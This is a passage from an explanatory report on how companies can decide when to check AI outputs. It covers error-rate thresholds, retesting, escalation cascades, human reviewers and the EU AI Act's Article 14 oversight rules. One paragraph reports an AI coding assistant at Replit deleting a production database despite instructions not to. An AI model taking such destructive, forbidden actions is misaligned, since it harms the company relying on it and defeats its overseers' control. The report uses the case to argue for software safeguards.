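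Suppose a team grades 50 outputs a week from a model with a 1% error rate. It will find at least one error in about 40% of weeks, so a single error is weak evidence that the rate has risen. It would find three or more in only 1.4% of weeks. If the rate rose to 5%, the team would find three or more in 46% of weeks and would typically notice the change within two or three weeks. Dozens of bad outputs might already be in use by then, so a team that needs to notice sooner has to grade a larger sample.

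#### Retesting after a change

Two hundred error-free trials with one model are weak evidence that its replacement will be reliable. The new model may be better on average but worse on some of the tasks that matter to the company. Changes to the model's setup, such as the written skills in Tank and Nama's experiment, also weaken the evidence from earlier trials.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals even if nobody has deliberately changed the agent, because databases move, data formats change and people revise the documents it reads. Otherwise, reliability could decline without anyone noticing. A company can keep the cost of this low by saving a set of past tasks with verified answers and running each new version of the agent on them several times. It should occasionally add new tasks, since a fixed set gradually stops resembling current work. Until the test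 results are available, the safest course is to return to closer review of the agent's work.

### Escalating to a stronger model or a person

A company can also try the cheap model first and pass only the doubtful cases to a more expensive one, which researchers call a cascade. The savings depend on whether the doubtful cases are the ones the cheap model gets wrong, a property the Princeton study measured as discrimination.

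Zellinger and Thomson give a formula for the error rate of a cascade. If the cheap model passes on a share p of the tasks,

error rate = (1 − p) × e_cheap + p × e_frontier + C_frontier − C_cheap

The first two terms give the error rate if the company chose at random which tasks to pass to the frontier model. C_cheap is the covariance between passing on a task and the cheap model getting it wrong, so it is large when the cheap model's confidence is low on the answers it gets wrong. C_frontier is the same covariance for the frontier model's errors. It reduces the benefit of passing on tasks selectively, because tasks that are hard for one model are often hard for the other.

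Suppose the cheap model from the earlier example hands 200 of 1,000 tasks to the frontier model, including 30 of the 50 it would get wrong. The frontier model gets six of those 200 wrong, and the cheap model gets 20 of the remaining 800 wrong. That makes 26 errors, a rate of 2.6%, at a cost of $0.25 per task. Picking the 200 tasks at random would cost the same and leave an error rate of 4.2%.

| Arrangement, without human checks | L = $5 | L = $20 | L = $200 |
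|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | $0.30 | $1.05 | $10.05 |
| Escalation at random | $0.46 | $1.09 | $8.65 |
| Escalation of doubtful cases | $0.38 | $0.77 | $5.45 |
| Frontier model only | $1.05 | $1.20 | $3.00 |

With these numbers, escalating the doubtful cases is the cheapest option when an error costs between about $8 and $47. Above that, the errors the cheap model doesn't flag cost more than the company saves. Escalating cases at random is never the cheapest option.

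In Zellinger and Thomson's experiment, a cascade was useful only at much lower error costs. They tried three models as the first stage, with Qwen3 235B as the stronger model, and had each first-stage model estimate the chance that its own answer was right. Without counting the cost of waiting, using Qwen3 alone was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. When they priced waiting time at $0.50 a minute, that threshold rose to $10, because Qwen3 takes a long time to reason and the cascade often avoids the wait.

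The cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B did much better. It beat Qwen3 alone for errors costing up to $10,000, although Llama 3.1 405B on its own was less accurate than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. Zellinger and Thomson attribute this to Llama 3.1 405B's better judgement of its own answers, and their measurements of C_cheap support this explanation. The result at the highest error costs should be treated with caution, because the test had only 250 questions. At $10,000 per error, a single question changes the average cost by $40, far more than any difference in the price of the models, so one or two lucky answers could have decided the comparison. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers, although it had the correct ones to compare them with.

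The models are old now, and mathematics questions with numerical answers differ from most office work. Even so, a first-stage model probably still needs to detect its own mistakes as well as be cheap. A company can't assume that newer cheap models do this better, since Rabanser and colleagues found no general improvement in discrimination on GAIA.

A failed exact test, a missing source or a disagreement between two runs may be a better trigger for handing a task to the stronger model than the first model's own confidence. If the company can tell beforehand that a task is hard, for example from the number of files involved, it can send the task straight to the stronger model and avoid paying for both.

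The last stage can be a person. The threshold works the same way for a single output as for a whole task, so if an error would lose $200, a person should check any output with more than a 1.5% chance of being wrong. Few models' stated confidence is likely to be accurate enough to distinguish a 1% chance of error from a 2% chance, so the company would have to group outputs by stated confidence and measure the error rate in each group. Escalation may also help reviewers stay alert, because errors are more common among the cases they see. In the example above, the cheap model was wrong on 15% of the tasks it escalated, compared with 5% of all its tasks.

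### Rare errors with large losses

The threshold formula uses an average loss, and a few severe errors can make up most of that average. Suppose a model gets 1% of outputs wrong. Of every 100 errors, 99 cost $50 each and one costs $100,000. A manager who has seen only the $50 errors would set L at $50, calculate a threshold of 7.1% and stop checking. The true average loss is about $1,050, which gives a threshold of 0.27%, so the company should check every output.

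The severe error happens once in 10,000 outputs, so a trial of 200 outputs has only a 2% chance of including one. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 outputs without a severe error to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Engineers in dangerous industries face the same difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton note that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Test flights alone could not demonstrate this, because it would take three billion hours without a catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint.

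For office work, the best response is often to limit what a model can do. Rabanser and colleagues cite the coding service Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a production database despite being told not to. A software block on deletion would have been more reliable than a written instruction. Backups help by reducing L. If restoring a backup turns a $20,000 loss into a $200 one, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.014% to 1.5% with the same model.

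The company can also set a separate threshold for each kind of error. If an agent drafts every invoice, the company might check the wording of only a sample but have a program stop any payment above a certain amount until somebody approves it.

### Losses that have no price

A false accusation of fraud or a wrong drug dose can do irreversible harm that money can't compensate for, and putting a price on that harm may be impossible or plainly wrong. Often one person saves money by skipping the check and another suffers from the error, so even a correctly calculated average cost could justify treating someone unfairly.

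A company can instead limit the share of outputs that are still wrong after the check, which is e × (1 − d). If the limit is one in 10,000 and the model makes errors on 1% of outputs, the check must catch 99% of those errors. None of the experiments on human reviewers in the previous section came close to that rate. The company would have to add exact tests, find a better model or keep the task for people. The cost of checking matters here only if it makes using the model too expensive to be worthwhile.

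Measurement is still just as important, because a limit is useless if nobody knows e or d. People doing the work by hand also make errors. If they exceed the limit more often than the model does with a good check, refusing to delegate would do more harm than delegating.

### Autonomy and responsibility

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent does without supervision, the more reliable it should have to be. They suggest that coding assistants became popular despite frequent mistakes because a programmer reviews each suggestion before it takes effect. A customer-service agent that issues refunds has no such reviewer. In their example, a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant but unacceptable for an agent that works without supervision.

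They propose that companies require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to live use, much as an aircraft needs certification before it enters service. They don't say what the minimums should be, and they warn that a good score alone doesn't justify deployment. The threshold formula can give a figure for the error rate, but not for consistency.

This argument holds only if the reviewer catches errors. An agent whose reviewer catches only 20% of them is hardly safer than one running unattended. The company should therefore relax its standard for a supervised agent only as far as the measured catch rate allows.

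Another objection is that some decisions need a responsible person, however accurate the model is. Someone refused a loan may want to know who decided, hear why, and ask that person to reconsider. A lower error rate doesn't provide any of this. The threshold can show how carefully a person should check for mistakes, but not whether a person should make the decision.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

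Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples. The use matters more than the model, so an assistant that falls outside Article 14 when a company uses it to summarise news articles could come under it when the company uses it to screen job applicants.

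The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it, or do both. As appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

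- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt, for example with a stop button.

Article 14 sets no error rate, doesn't exempt very accurate systems, and doesn't generally require a person to check every output. Its strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

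The obligations for high-risk AI were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers rushed the amendments through before that date, and the changes took effect on 27 July. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the examples above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

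These rules generally apply to systems put on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the law relies on human oversight without evidence that it works. The experiments in the previous section only partly support this objection, since reviewers' success depended heavily on their expertise and on the conditions. Article 14 of the Act does name automation bias as a problem, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it, and an employer could meet the oversight requirement on paper with a reviewer who approves nearly everything. Planting known errors in the reviewer's queue would show whether the oversight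 works.
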